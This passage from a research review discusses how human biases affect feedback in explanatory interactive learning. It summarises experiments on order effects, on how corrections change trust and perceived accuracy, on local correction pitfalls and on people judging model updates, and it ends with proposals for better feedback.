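A person who sees twenty good explanations in a row might stop checking carefully. A 2021 experiment by Nourani and colleagues supported this concern. People who saw an AI succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while those who saw it fail early underestimated it. But the participants chose which cases to inspect and could not correct the AI's outputs, so their task differed from explanatory interactive learning.

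*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports a closer test, with 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs that each contained a face. A blue box showed where a classifier had supposedly found the face, and participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could control exactly when the box was wrong.

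In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 boxes, of which 60% were correct. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images, with a fake update between them. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. In the second, 60% were correct for every group.

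| | Model seems to improve | Model stays the same | Model seems to get worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: share of the face inside people's final box | 76% | 75% | 76% |
| First experiment: overlap with the model's wrong boxes, difficult images | 19% | 24% | 24% |
| First experiment: rating of the model's accuracy and trustworthiness, out of 7 | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |
| Second experiment, second session: share of the face inside people's final box | 78% | 78% | 78% |
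| Second experiment, second session: overlap with the model's boxes | 63% | 62% | 61% |
| Second experiment, second session: rating of the model, out of 7 | 3.38 | 3.43 | 3.34 |

The clearest effect of order is in the second row. People who saw many mistakes early stayed about 5 points further from the model's wrong boxes, but only when the face was hard to find. This effect is in the same direction as in the earlier study by Nourani and colleagues, but much smaller. Pesenti and colleagues think the other differences, of a few points in how accurately people handled correct and incorrect boxes, could be noise. They conclude that order is not a serious problem for explanatory interactive learning.

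The evidence against a large order effect is fairly good for this task, since the samples were big and the researchers measured what people did as well as what they reported. The finding may not apply to harder judgements. Anyone can recognize a face and so knows where the box belongs. A dermatologist who sees a heat map on the edge of a lesion has no such simple check, so her earlier impression of the classifier may influence her feedback more.

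The feedback was satisfactory only on easy images, although Pesenti and colleagues call its quality generally satisfactory. The model's own boxes covered 65% of the face on average, because 60% of them were perfect, 20% covered a quarter of the face, and 20% missed it. After people corrected the boxes, coverage rose to 88% on easy images but was only 62% on difficult ones.

So on difficult images, the feedback as a whole was no better than leaving the boxes alone. People improved the boxes that were wrong but also moved many that were right, so boxes that had covered the whole face now covered 67% of it on average. A model trained on these corrections would fix some of its errors but learn new ones, which is error shifting caused by the critic. The heavy blur and six-second limit made the task unusually hard, and people with more time would presumably do better. Still, simulated feedback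 cannot show this problem, because a program that is given the right answer never changes an explanation that is already right.

### Do corrections change how people see the system?

People who correct a system's mistakes might come to think it makes more of them than it does. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) investigated this in three experiments. The systems never learned from the feedback and were right 80% of the time in every round, so any change in accuracy that people perceived was an illusion.

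In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which a system had supposedly detected faces. Half only said whether each result was right, while the others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. Within each half, some people heard that the system would learn from their answers, and others heard that researchers would use the answers for quality control.

The abstract reports that feedback on such objective errors lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the detailed results are weaker. Compared with people who only judged the results, people who corrected the boxes thought the system had changed for the worse. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their estimates of its accuracy (p = 0.050) or in their trust. An earlier study by the same researchers found both effects, but the new experiment reuses that study's data for two of its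 four groups, so it is not an independent confirmation. Whether people believed the system was learning made no significant difference.

The feedback in the other two experiments left more room for opinion. A classifier decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook and highlighted the five words that contributed most to its decision. One group gave no feedback for the system to learn from, another corrected the decision, and a third also chose better words. The second experiment had 144 online workers, and the third had 94 students who saw the passages in varying orders. The kind of feedback did not significantly affect trust or perceived accuracy in either experiment.

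Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting an obvious mistake draws attention to the system's faults, while choosing the best words feels like teaching the system one's own way of thinking. This may be right, but the experiments cannot establish it because the tasks also differed in many other ways. For example, one used text instead of images, and the highlighted words explained the decision much more than a box around a face did. Everyone in the feedback groups had to give feedback, whereas users of real systems can usually choose whether to.

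The change in people's impressions over time is more troubling. In the photograph task, they thought the system was getting less accurate, and in both text experiments they thought it was getting more accurate. This happened even in the group that had no reason to expect any change. The students also rated the highlighted words as more relevant in the last round than in the first.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that this may be because people gradually adjusted their thinking to fit how the system worked. In a real training loop, this would make it hard to tell whether the system had improved. If a dermatologist approves more heat maps in the third round than in the first, the classifier may have learned from her, or she may have become used to its maps. A developer could check by mixing some of the old maps into later rounds and seeing whether she now rates them more highly.

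### Corrections that help one case and harm others

Even accurate comments on one case can make a model worse overall. *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (Wu, Weld and Heer, 2019) examines what happens when people choose which features a classifier should use to tell positive texts from negative ones. Wu and colleagues conclude from user experiments and simulations that changing features this way does not improve the model on average and may make it generalize less well. They warn that quick cycles of correction can be dangerous if they encourage people to act on single cases without considering the whole model.

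For example, suppose the word "funny" appears in 100 film reviews, 80 positive and 20 negative. A person sees a negative review that the classifier has labeled positive because of this word, and deletes the word from the model. Her objection is reasonable, since the review says the film is not funny. Deleting the word could correct up to 20 reviews, but it could also cause errors on up to 80 that the classifier had labeled correctly. The correction looks like a success to her because she sees only the one review.

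This is especially dangerous when a correction applies everywhere, as when someone edits a rule or a weight. A wrong mask on one photograph does less damage, but many masks can have the same effect if people keep objecting to a feature that is usually useful. The same problem may be one reason the word lists that EluciDebug's users tuned by hand did no better than ordinary training on the same few labels.

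### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

People could reject a harmful update if they recognized it. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested whether people can recognize such updates, with 280 participants and a simulated agent that moved around a grid. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants knew these scores and practised the game before teaching.

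In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent play and marked any action she would have done differently. The program had several ready-made versions of the agent and chose the one that agreed most with all her corrections so far. She could then accept or reject that version. A control group received every update automatically.

In the control group, 74% of the updates raised the agent's score on the board where the person had given feedback, but only 65% raised its average score across 18 different boards. About a third of the updates therefore brought no general improvement, even though people knew the goal exactly and could easily see the agent's mistakes. The gap between the two figures is another sign that corrections work better on the cases people see than on other cases.

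The other participants watched the old and new versions side by side. One group saw both versions play on the board the participants had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two versions' scores differed most. When an update had made the agent worse in general, people who saw the corrected board made the right choice 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. People who saw the board with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

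Replaying the corrected board seems to mislead people because it shows the place where their feedback is most likely to have worked. People still rated it higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, at 5.06 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.55 for the board with the largest difference. Showing the board with the largest difference led to better agents, with a final average score of 9.77 against 8.11 in the control group, although part of this gain comes from people being able to reject updates at all.

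The main weakness of this method is that the program used the true scoring rule to choose the board with the largest difference between the old and new versions. A developer who has such a rule could test the update directly, without asking for a person's opinion. People's judgement matters most when nobody can write the rule down. In that case, a program could look for situations where the two versions behave most differently, regardless of which is better, but Solomon and colleagues did not test that. Their agent also switched between ready-made versions instead of training on the feedback, and a small grid has far fewer situations to compare than driving or conversation.

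### Ways to get better feedback

The measure with the best direct evidence is showing people where the old and new versions differ most. After an update to a skin classifier, for example, the dermatologist could be shown the photographs whose diagnosis changed most, instead of the one they had just corrected. This would also help with local corrections, because a person who deleted "funny" would see the positive reviews that the classifier now gets wrong.

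Another proposal is to ask for the person's reason before showing the machine's. The dermatologist would write "irregular border" and only then see the heat map highlighting the ruler. The program would keep her first answer even if she changed her mind, so a developer could see how often the map influenced her. Ghai and colleagues suggest having people judge first, or showing a partial explanation that does not reveal the prediction, but they tested neither.

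The experiment by Buck and colleagues gives the idea some indirect support, since people who did not see the AI's explanations gave reasons that were less like the AI's. But those people had seen its predictions, and they never saw its explanations afterwards. It is therefore unclear how much of the benefit would remain once people saw the map, or whether they would accept the extra work. Leaving out the explanation would protect people's independence, but it would also hide any shortcut they had not already suspected.

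Pesenti and colleagues recommend randomizing the order of cases to prevent order effects within a session. This is easy to do, but it would probably not improve feedback much, because those effects were small in their experiments. They also suggest that telling people about an update may help them judge the new model afresh. However, everyone in their second experiment was told about the pretended update, so there was no uninformed group for comparison.

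Ghai and colleagues propose several other measures that still need testing. Sliders might lead people to specify the size of a correction as well as its direction, and simpler explanations might let them give each case more attention. A program could ask people to confirm earlier corrections, which would catch some slips. It could also compare feedback from several people, preferably collected before they see the machine's explanation, so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes.
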